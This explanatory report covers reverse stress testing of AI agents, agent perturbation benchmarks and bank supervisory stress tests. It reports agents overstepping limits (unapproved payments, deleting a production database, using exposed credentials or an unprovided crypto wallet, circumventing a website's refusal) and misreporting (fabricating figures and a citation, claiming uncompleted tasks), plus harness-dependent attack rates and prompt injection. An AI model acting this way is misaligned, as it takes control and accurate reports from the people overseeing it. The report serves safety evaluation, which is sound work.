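# Reverse stress testing of AI agents: searching for the conditions under which a deployed agent becomes unsafe

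## What does it mean to stress-test an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action, often over many steps and with little human review. A chatbot can give a bad answer, but an agent can also send an email, delete a file or pay out money, so its errors can have direct effects outside the conversation. Stress-testing an agent means running it under difficult conditions to see whether it does something harmful.

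Evaluators can stress-test an AI agent in two ways. In a fixed-scenario test, they choose the conditions and observe the outcome. In a reverse stress test, a term from bank supervision, they start with a bad outcome and look for plausible conditions that produce it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve System, argue that the reverse method matters most when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. They think this is the normal situation with AI agents. Whether they are right depends on how agents fail and how well a search can find those failures.

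### The deployed agent

An evaluator has to test the whole deployed agent, meaning the model with its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and users. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates; the tools it can use, such as an email account or an expenses system; and the environment, which determines what files and systems it can reach. A well-trained model can still do damage if one of its tools permits too much. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, likewise treats safety as a property of model, harness and environment together.

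Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured how much the rest of an agent affects its safety by keeping the model fixed. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone, and then to the same model inside five harnesses for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as receiving harmful help if at least one answer was harmful. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests alone, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. The other two harnesses barely changed the rate. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, none of the five harnesses raised the rate for plain requests, but an attack that kept rewording its requests based on earlier answers was more successful against every harness than against the model alone.

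These results measure misuse, so they don't show how often an agent goes wrong for an honest user. They do show that a safety result for a model may not hold for an agent that contains it. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) found the same in another setting. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded between 12.6% and 54.7% of the time depending on the harness, while the agent completed more than 92% of its ordinary tasks in all three harnesses. An evaluator therefore has to test the system that people will use, and test it again when someone changes its instructions or tools.

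### Safety failures and task failures

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a database and pays refunds through a payment tool. It may pay up to €200 on its own. Above that limit, it must send a request to a member of staff through an approval service and wait for approval. A run counts as a safety failure if the total paid out for one purchase exceeds €200 and no approval for it was on record beforehand. The rule uses the total for each purchase because otherwise the agent could pay €350 as two refunds of €175 and pass.

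A safety failure is different from doing the job badly. If the agent refuses a €50 refund to a customer who deserved it, it has failed at its task but has not exceeded its authority. Suppose instead that it pays a fully deserved €350 refund without asking anyone. It has completed the task, but this is still a safety failure because the shop set the limit so that a person would look at large payments before the money left.

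*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two real failures of this kind: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper deliberately excludes safety from its overall reliability score, because averaging would make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% look fairly good.

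A stress test can also make an incompetent agent look safe. An agent that never manages to open the payment tool, for example, will never make an unauthorised payment. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each of its 212 risky software tasks with a harmless twin that has a similar workflow. A run on the risky task counts towards the safety score only if the agent has completed the twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins but caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. This shows that a competent agent can still be unsafe, but the benchmark's risks are attacks, so 20.9% is not an estimate of how often the agent would cause harm in everyday use.

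A stress test also needs a judge, which is the model, program or person that applies the failure criterion to the recorded run. The judge needs better evidence than the agent's own account. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the judge should read the payment and approval logs. It should read them for the whole run, a point that *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes about agents in general. If the agent pays €350, notices its error and recovers the money, the final balance looks correct even though the agent made an unauthorised payment.

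### Conditions, runs and four questions

A condition is one setting of everything around the agent that a test can vary. For the refund agent, these might matter:

- The approval service is down.
- A note in the shop's policy file is ambiguous, for example "loyal customers get their money back right away".
- The same purchase appears twice in the order database, so that two refunds of €150 each seem to fall under the limit.
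- The customer is in a hurry and writes that the rent is due tonight.

Each of these is a perturbation, a controlled change from an ordinary condition. Each is also solvable, meaning that some safe course of action still completes the task or properly declines it. Here, the agent can always tell the customer that the refund has to wait for a member of staff. If there were no safe option, we would learn little about the agent from its failure.

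A little notation keeps the questions apart. Write *c* for a condition and *C* for the condition space, the set of all conditions that the test may try. Write *p*(*c*) for the probability of *c* in real use. A run *r* depends on *c* and also on chance, because a language model can respond differently to identical input. The failure criterion *F* assigns 1 to a run that counts as a safety failure and 0 to any other run. The probability of failure under a given condition is then

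*f*(*c*) = Pr[ *F*(*r*) = 1 | *c* ].

With this, an evaluator can ask four different things.

1. Does the agent fail at this *c*? The answer is an estimate of *f*(*c*) for one chosen condition, which takes repeated runs.
2. Does any plausible *c* make it fail? The answer is yes if *C* contains a plausible condition for which *f*(*c*) reaches some stated threshold.
3. Which failing *c* is the most likely? Among the conditions that reach the threshold, it is the one with the largest *p*(*c*).
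4. How often does the agent fail in use? This is the failure rate, the sum of *p*(*c*) × *f*(*c*) over all conditions in real use.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation have worked on such questions for years. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any failing condition, most-likely failure analysis as finding the most likely one, and failure probability estimation as working out the failure rate. In its basic set-up, the disturbances determine everything that happens, so each sequence of disturbances either causes a failure or doesn't. Tests of an agent built on a language model also need the threshold, because the same condition may produce a failure in one run out of a hundred.

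Corso and colleagues also explain why search is especially well suited to finding safety failures. A safety property is a claim that some bad event will never happen, so one recorded run in which it happens refutes the claim. A property such as "the customer eventually gets the refund" is harder to refute by example, since the money might still arrive later.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can lie. Suppose that every refund request falls under exactly one of six conditions.

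| Condition | Share of requests, *p*(*c*) | Chance of failure, *f*(*c*) | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent customer | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Approval service down | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Ambiguous policy note | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate order | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Service down and ambiguous note together | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |

The failure rate is 0.08%, and three quarters of the failures come from a combination that occurs in 0.1% of requests. The most likely failing condition depends on how often a condition must cause failure to count. It is the outage alone if the threshold is a 1% chance of failure, and the combination if the threshold is 50%.

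### Which test answers which question

A fixed-scenario test is the natural way to check how the agent behaves under a condition the evaluator already has in mind. Suppose the evaluator of the refund agent runs the ordinary request and each of the four single changes 20 times. Only the outage can cause a failure, and it does so in 1% of runs, so the agent has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of passing every run. The combination that causes most of the failures isn't on the list, so more runs of the same list would never reveal it.

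An evaluator can also estimate the failure rate from a fixed set of conditions, but only by drawing the conditions in proportion to real use, for example by randomly sampling past requests, or by knowing *p*(*c*) well enough to weight the results. When failures are rare, this takes many tests. With a failure rate of 0.08%, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 45% chance of containing no failures.

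A reverse stress test addresses the existence question directly. The evaluator fixes the unauthorised payment as the target and tries changes singly and together, keeping those that seem to bring the agent closer to it. Once the evaluator tries the outage and the ambiguous note together, five runs are enough to expose the failure with 99% probability. If the evaluator knows *p*(*c*), they can also favour likely conditions to look for the most likely failure. When nobody knows *p*(*c*), which is often the case, plausibility has to mean something weaker, namely how well a condition passes a stated test of realism.

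The search alone cannot measure the failure rate. It targets failures, so the number it finds depends on how long it runs and how good its method is. It might find fifty wordings of the ambiguous note that all lead to an unauthorised payment, and the rate in the shop would still be eight in 10,000. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that *C* contains no failing condition. Confidence grows with the amount of searching, but an agent is too complicated for every condition to be tested.

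### Benign conditions and attacks

All the conditions in the table are benign, meaning that nobody is trying to make the agent misbehave. If a customer hid a line in an email telling the agent that the manager had already approved the payment, that would be a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. The US standards agency, NIST, makes much the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which lists attacks and deliberately planted backdoors separately from harm that an uncompromised model causes by its own behaviour. Some cases are borderline, such as a customer who makes up the overdue rent to get paid faster, but most fall clearly on one side.

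This report is mainly about harm under benign conditions. The term "adversary" can mislead here, because Corso and colleagues use it for whatever chooses the disturbances. In a reverse stress test, the adversary is the evaluator's search procedure, and the condition it finds may be just a server outage on a busy day.

Benign conditions can bring out different faults. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, study agents that operate a computer. They count only harm that the agent works towards deliberately, usually because it has misread what the user wanted, and exclude slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save.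 They tell the two apart using the agent's written reasoning, which they admit is an imperfect guide. Under the refund agent's cruder failure criterion, a €350 payment without approval counts whether the agent misread the amount or decided that the rule did not apply, since the shop has lost control of the money either way. The reason matters later, when someone has to repair the agent.

The wording of a task can be enough to change an agent's behaviour, even without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies coding agents that exceed what the user authorised while doing harmless tasks they could have finished without doing so. Removing the declaration of consent from the prompts raised the rate of such overreach by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model compared.

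## What should a fixed set of perturbations vary?

An evaluator can change more around an agent than the wording of its task. A perturbation suite is a fixed set of such changes applied to a set of tasks, so that anyone can repeat the test on another agent or a later version of the same agent. To build a suite, the evaluator decides what to change and how strongly, checks that each changed task still has a safe solution, and runs both the changed task and the original. Most published suites measure whether the agent still finishes its task, which is not a very good guide to whether it stays safe.

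### Choosing what to change

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, divide what an agent reads into four parts: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of its tools. Each part can lack something the agent needs, contain something irrelevant, or contain an error. Four parts and three types of change give 12 families of perturbation. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

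| | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | No order number | A long story about an earlier order | A misspelled product name |
| Policy file | No mention of who approves large refunds | Last year's procedure beside the current one | Payment listed before approval |
| Notes from earlier conversations | No record that the shop has already refunded €150 | Another customer's complaint | A past refund filed under the wrong order |
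| Tool descriptions | No mention that the payment tool needs an approval number | A second, almost identical payment tool | A wrong name for the approval tool |

Filling in such a grid helps an evaluator notice gaps, since someone who thinks mainly about difficult customers might otherwise never vary the tool descriptions. But the grid doesn't cover a tool that fails in the middle of a run.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include such failures in *AgentRobustBench*. Their 22 types of perturbation fall into four groups: noisy text, such as typos and paraphrases; confusing tools, such as two with the same name; misleading information about tools, such as a wrong tool whose name suggests speed or a low price; and errors at run time, such as timeouts, malformed replies and refused permission. They applied each type to whichever of 199 clean samples it fitted, producing 3,522 perturbed samples.

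Agents that use websites need other perturbations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran every task in one clean and six altered versions. They distorted the layout, cluttered the page code, added pop-ups and made some actions fail. In the last two versions, some buttons needed a double click, and they told the agent this in only one of the two.

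### Severity, checks and repeated runs

A suite with several levels of severity can show how much disturbance an agent tolerates before it fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses one scale for rewording requests and another for tool faults. Light rewording swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements, and medium rewording adds paraphrases, irrelevant remarks and corrections halfway through the request. About 7.5% of tool calls go wrong at the light level, 17.5% at the medium level and 27.5% at the heavy level. Gupta also defined a heavy level for rewording, but tested nothing above medium on either scale.

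Scales like these measure how much the evaluator changed, which may have little to do with how much the change disrupts the agent. When Xu and colleagues removed a tool from Hunyuan-3-High's tool list, the model's success rate fell by 5.3 percentage points. When they kept the tool but made its description false, the rate fell by 21.1 points. They explain that a missing tool is conspicuous and the agent can work around it, while a false description causes no error, so the agent gets no warning. There were only 19 edits of each kind, on different mixes of tasks, but the result is a good reason to set severity levels by trial runs rather than by the size of the edit.

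Each change must also preserve the task's meaning and keep the task solvable. Xu and colleagues had a separate language model check every candidate on four points: only the intended part has changed, the goal is the same, at least one route still leads to the right outcome, and the task still runs. If an edit removes something the agent needs, the agent can ask a simulated user, who supplies it. Bai and colleagues have better evidence that their tasks are solvable, because computer science graduate students completed every task in every altered version, in about ten steps or fewer on average.

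A check can also be too strict for a safety test. Xu and colleagues open their paper with an outdated policy document that leads an agent to approve a forbidden refund, yet their instructions for generating edits forbid any change to the value of a number or date. Under this rule, a suite could garble how a €200 refund limit is written but could not replace it with last year's limit of €500. A safety evaluator would want to test that replacement, provided the agent can find the current limit elsewhere.

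The evaluator then pairs each perturbed run with a clean run of the same task. Without the clean run, the evaluator can't tell whether the change caused a failure. One run of each is not enough, because an agent's behavior varies between runs. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time with or without the change will pass the clean run and fail the perturbed one in 21% of pairs (0.7 × 0.3). Xu and colleagues ran each version once. Their averages are informative because they cover 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark, but the result of any single pair may be due to chance, and each clean score is based on only 25 runs.

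Gupta reports the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds with probability *p* in each, this chance is *p* to the power of *k*, so an agent with a 90% success rate succeeds in all of eight runs only 43% of the time. Gupta used just two runs per setting. Zhou and colleagues instead turned off the model's random sampling, which makes results easier to reproduce but leaves out variation that users may well encounter.

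### What the suites have found

Agents cope fairly well with untidy input but much worse with errors or misleading information in their environment. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%, run-time errors by roughly 30%, and misleading information about tools by roughly 40%. All 21 models tested except OpenAI's o4-mini were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the drops may differ in size for today's leading agents.

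Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger models. Each of their tasks has several checkpoints, and agents passed 54% of them on the clean websites. Cluttered page code reduced this to 50%, and giving actions a 35% chance of failing reduced it to 46%. When some buttons needed a double click without any notice on the page, agents passed 26%. Adding a written notice raised this to only 31%. The agents seem to have kept following a habit about how websites work even when the page contradicted it.

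Xu and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Perturbation lowered their clean scores by an average of 21.8% on tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and by 26.4% on tasks that use a range of software applications. The most damaging perturbation depended on the tasks. Faulty or cluttered procedures caused much of the drop on the professional tasks, while missing information in the user's request was by far the most damaging on the software tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general index of capability, but on the professional tasks Pro's score fell by 4.4% and Flash's by 46.6%. So an evaluator can't simply reuse another study's list of the worst perturbations.

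Agents also tend not to notice when something is wrong. Xu and colleagues read the records of all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the clean run and failed the perturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Most often it accepted a corrupted value and carried it through to the final answer. Bai and colleagues found that, under the changed click rules, agents claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. For the shop this is more worrying than the lost refunds, because an agent that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to ask staff about it.

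### What task success tells about safety

All four suites count completed tasks, so they can rank an unsafe agent above a safe one. Suppose the approval service is down and 100 customers are each owed €350. A suite that counts refunds would give a perfect robustness score to an agent that ignores the limit on unapproved refunds and pays all 100 customers, and a score of zero to one that asks them to wait.

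When a run-time error makes the first tool call fail in *AgentRobustBench*, a model that tries the correct tool again earns full credit and a model that gives up earns nothing, even if the error was a refusal of permission. This rule is sensible for a brief fault but poor for a payment limit, where stopping may be the right response. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. Its persistence made it better at hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

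A drop in task success shows that the perturbation affects the agent's decisions, so the evaluator should examine those runs for unsafe actions. However, the drop could consist entirely of harmless refusals, and the absence of a drop is not evidence of safety, because agents can complete tasks unsafely. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, and one of its categories consists of honest but ambiguous instructions. Of the runs in that category that completed the task, only 7.35% were safe, a lower share than in any category involving an attack. The agents often filled in the missing details themselves instead of asking.

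Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, also measured safety directly. They gave two open models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums. The requests were of five kinds, one plain and four that put pressure on the model, with 50 of each. They ran every request on both models without tools, with tools in a bank that let violations through, and with tools in a bank that blocked them, for 1,500 runs in total. The table shows the share of runs with tools in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

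| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous: the transfer is called an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Complex: the model must do arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Authority: the request claims administrative permission | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency: much depends on the transfer | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations, but their comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to. A model without tools could not have made a forbidden transfer, and Mistral without tools still gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of runs of a given kind. The table is more useful for choosing perturbations. Ambiguity and arithmetic caused more violations than emergencies or claims of authority, which most people would probably think of first. Llama broke the rules in 85% of ambiguous requests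 but also in 63% of plain ones, so the ambiguous wording accounts for 22 points. Without that baseline, an evaluator would have blamed the wording for the full 85%. Both models are old and the study covers one task, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The study also counts blocked attempts. A safety suite should do the same, because the block is part of the test environment and may be absent in deployment. With complex requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs in the bank that blocked violations and completed one in 41% of runs in the bank that allowed them. These are different runs, so we can't use the gap to work out how many attempts the block stopped. But someone checking only the final balances in the first bank would have seen none of the attempts.

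Combining safety checks into one score can also hide unsafe actions. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) has separate checks for ambiguous goals and for tool errors. After a tool error, admitting the failure counts for 35% of the score, inventing no results for 30%, recovering or deferring safely for 20%, and taking no unsafe action afterwards for 15%. An agent that meets the first three criteria and then does something far outside its authority can therefore still score 85%. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their reliability score because of this same problem with averages. For the refund agent, it is better to report two results for each perturbation: the share of tasks it handled properly and the share of runs that met the failure criterion.

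### Where good perturbations come from

An evaluator does better to start from things that have gone wrong than to invent perturbations from scratch. Zhou and colleagues tied each of their 22 types to a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub or to a published study, and checked the contents of every bug report by hand. In one report, a popular framework for building agents had no default time limit for requests, so a slow tool could leave an agent waiting forever. In another, the agent's software froze when two tool servers had registered the same tool name, a problem few people would have thought of unprompted.

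A company that already runs an agent can also use its logs. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to examine users' responses and find misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for. To turn such a case into a perturbation, the evaluator has to know what caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts possible causes into those in the system itself, those in its context and those in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends that companies keep activity logs and details of the tools involved, which an evaluator also needs to rebuild the situation.

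Developers have begun to publish incidents too. In September 2026, OpenAI set up a voluntary framework for disclosing cases in which its agents misbehave (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). One model could not find some earnings figures for a California county, even after using exposed credentials without permission, and made the figures up. Another had solved a problem by writing code but had to give a web citation, so it created a file to cite. By mid-October the disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent found a way around a government website's refusal to provide data. In another, an agent used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and paid for something it needed.

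The situations that led to these actions are ordinary. A figure is unavailable, an instruction calls for something that doesn't exist, a website denies access, or a task costs money and the agent has none. All of these would fit easily into a suite for the refund agent. The incidents OpenAI described in July began just as ordinarily. One agent noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason. Another found that all its commands were hanging and tried to kill every process it could, but the command timed out before it ran.

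OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents it had observed and found that improving a model on them also made it behave more safely in use, but it still concluded that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour. Published incidents are a biased sample, because disclosure is voluntary and someone has to notice the incident first. They are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but not of how often it does. In October, OpenAI added four incidents from June, three of which it had learned about only in August or September. Other developers' models have also had accidents. An AI-written summary for OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage.

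Replaying an incident exactly is also a narrow test, particularly if the developer has since trained the model on it. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), by an engineer who spent decades verifying computer chips and self-driving vehicles, suggests ways to broaden the test for one such incident. OpenAI had told its model to post some results only on Slack, but the instructions of the benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, and the model posted them there publicly. The post suggests varying where each instruction comes from, how the two conflict, whether the action can be undone, and whether the conflict arises early or late in the run. It also compares OpenAI's published tests with its written rules for model behaviour. It found 47 test prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause that mattered in this case,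 which covers users who leave some decisions to the material a tool returns. OpenAI says that it also tests agents with internal evaluations.

### Combinations of changes

The number of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable when several things vary. If each of the 12 families in the grid above can be absent, mild or severe, there are 3^12, or 531,441, conditions. At one minute per run, trying each of them once would take about a year of computing time.

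Changing one factor at a time takes only 25 conditions, the clean one and two for each factor. *AgentPerturb* and *StressWeb* work this way, which lets the evaluator tell which change caused a failure. But real failures may need several things to coincide. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to his explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox or automatic review, and the model then made a mistake while setting up a temporary directory. A test that changed only one of those settings might have missed the problem.

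A pairwise covering design is a compromise between these extremes. It is a small set of conditions arranged so that, for any two factors, every combination of their levels occurs at least once. Here is one for three factors of the refund agent with two levels each:

| Condition | Approval service | Policy note | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Clear | Patient |
| 2 | Working | Ambiguous | Urgent |
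| 3 | Down | Clear | Urgent |
| 4 | Down | Ambiguous | Patient |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so these four conditions cover every pair that the full set of eight would. Condition 4 includes the combination of outage and ambiguous note that caused most of the failures in the earlier invented example.

The reduction in conditions grows with the number of factors. Twelve factors at three levels form 66 pairs with nine combinations of levels each, or 594 combinations in total, but each condition covers 66 of them, and 27 conditions are enough to cover them all. One way to construct these conditions is to label each with three digits *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0, 1 or 2, and to set the level of each factor by a different sum, such as *a*, *a* + *b* or *a* + 2*b* + *c*, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. There are 13 such sums that aren't multiples of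 one another, one more than needed, and any two of them produce each of the nine combinations exactly three times. Computer searches have found designs with as few as 15 conditions for a problem of this size. With 20 runs per condition, the 27-condition design takes 540 runs, while testing every possible condition would take more than ten million.

A pairwise design, however, does not guarantee that any given combination of three factors will be tested. No condition in the small table combines an outage, an ambiguous note and an urgent customer. If the refund agent makes an unauthorised payment only when all three coincide, it will pass all four conditions however often the evaluator repeats them.

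With 12 factors, there are 220 ways to choose three and 27 combinations of levels for each choice, or 5,940 combinations in total. The 27-condition design happens to contain 88% of these. A 15-condition design can contain at most 15 of the 27 combinations for any three factors, so it misses at least 44%. An evaluator who suspects three particular factors can assign the sums so that the larger design covers all their combinations. Covering every combination of any three factors takes at least 27 conditions, and in practice more. For any four factors, it takes at least 81. An adaptive search avoids having to cover every combination by using earlier results to decide which to try next.

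Covering designs also need some care when the subject is an agent. If a condition includes an order database that is down, the agent may stop before it reads the policy note, so that condition doesn't test the note's effect. The evaluator has to check the records to confirm that the agent encountered each change. Some combinations will make the task unsolvable even though each change alone would not. For instance, if the email lacks the order number and the database that could supply it is down, the agent can't resolve the case unless it can ask the customer or leave the case for later. And when a condition with eight changes ends in an unauthorised payment, the evaluator still has to remove the changes one at a time, with repeated runs at each step, to learn which ones were necessary for the failure.

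## How do supervisors stress-test banks, and what have their scenarios missed?

In a conventional bank stress test, the supervisor sets one or two fixed scenarios, each a severe recession, and estimates how much of each bank's capital would survive. The test's usefulness depends heavily on choosing the right recession and modelling its effects correctly. Several institutions have passed such a test and then needed rescue within months.

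### From a recession to a capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and so the amount it can lose before its depositors and other lenders are at risk. Supervisors express capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, giving riskier assets more weight. The strictest of the usual measures, common equity tier 1 (CET1), counts little besides ordinary shares and retained profits.

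The test begins with a scenario, which sets out how unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables move over two or three years. Models then estimate what each bank would lose and earn along that path. For loans, the basic calculation is

loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of the defaulted money that the bank never recovers.

The supervisor subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, adds its income, divides the result by the bank's risk-weighted assets and compares that ratio with a threshold. An invented bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 12%. It has lent €80 billion. A model estimates that 5% of the loans would default in the scenario, and the bank would recover half the money, so it would lose €2 billion. It would lose another €1 billion on securities and earn €1 billion. Its ratio would fall to 10%,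 above the international minimum of 4.5%. If the model had estimated that 20% of the loans would default, the loan losses would be €8 billion, the ratio would fall to 4% and the bank would fail the test.

Modern bank stress tests date from the financial crisis. In February 2009, US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced a test of the 19 largest US banking organisations, each with assets of more than $100 billion (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*). Supervisors concluded that ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

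The US Federal Reserve now tests banks every year, using its own models and data that the banks supply. Its latest test covered 32 banks and assumed a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10% (Federal Reserve, 2026). In this scenario the banks lost about $708 billion, but their combined CET1 ratio, which the Federal Reserve put at 12.8% at the end of 2025, fell by only 1.6 points. Such results depend a good deal on projected income. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, the ratio fell by 0.2 points less than in the 2025 test because a 0.5-point improvement in projected interest income outweighed worse figures for bad loans and securities.

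In the European Union, the European Banking Authority coordinates a stress test every two years, and the 2025 round covered 64 banks. The banks calculate the results with their own models under common rules, and supervisors challenge figures that look too favourable. There is no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they decide how much extra capital to expect from each bank. In 2026, the European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test.

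### What a common scenario buys

Testing every bank against the same scenario lets supervisors and investors compare banks, at least when the same models produce the figures. If each bank chose its own scenario, a good result might only mean that the bank had chosen a mild recession.

Publishing comparable results can also calm a panic. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, writes that banks and regulators regard the tests that followed the 2008 crash as a great success because they restored confidence. Government support also helped. Frame and colleagues point out that the US Treasury was ready to provide capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise the money privately. So investors could believe a bad result without expecting the bank to collapse, and supervisors could risk publishing one.

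The third use is to set capital requirements. In the United States, the fall in a bank's capital ratio under the scenario, plus a year of planned dividends, determines its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. The buffer is never less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's capital falls below the minimum plus the buffer, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses, so banks have a strong reason to care about the details of the test.

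### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before the crisis, the United States had tied capital requirements to a stress test once, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee mortgages. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator, OFHEO, to check every quarter that they could survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

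Both companies reported more capital than the test required in each of the 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. To find out what had gone wrong, Frame and colleagues reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

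One fault was an outdated model. OFHEO had estimated the link between economic conditions and defaults from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and it never re-estimated that link, even though lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted, an error about as large as the one that caused the invented bank above to fail.

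To see whether updating the model would have helped, Frame and colleagues re-estimated it each quarter on newer loans, then again with extra information such as borrowers' credit scores. Updating alone produced a sharp rise in expected defaults from 2005. OFHEO's original model implied that the legal minimum capital was enough up to the second quarter of 2008, but the updated model with the extra information would have shown a shortage a year earlier.

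The scenario was also too mild. The law required OFHEO to base the test on the worst regional losses on record, so OFHEO used loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and assumed house prices would move as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. In this scenario, prices fell 11% from their peak, compared with 18% in the actual crash. They also rose for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become more likely to default. With actual house prices and the improved model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

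Frame and colleagues warn against concluding in hindsight that the scenario should have been harsher, because a scenario severe enough to rule out any failure would require more capital than the added safety is worth. In their view, the mild scenario explains why the companies failed despite the test, but doesn't show that the test itself was flawed. The outdated parameters are harder to excuse. They also criticize the test for ignoring growth. It covered only mortgages the companies already held, although loans made in 2007 and 2008 were the main cause of the companies' failure.

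### Irish banks and Dexia

In July 2010, European supervisors published the results of a stress test of 91 banks, of which seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but in November Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011, the Irish central bank ran a tougher test, with outside analysts estimating the loan losses, and found that these two banks needed another €18.5 billion in capital.

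Part of the gap reflects higher capital targets and a worsening economy. But the European test had also relied heavily on banks' own loss estimates, which were too low for Irish property loans. It left out the danger that depositors and lenders might withdraw their money. They did so in the autumn of 2010, and the banks came to depend on central banks for funding. The test also marked down the government bonds that banks held for trading but ignored falls in the market price of those they meant to keep, which made up most of their holdings.

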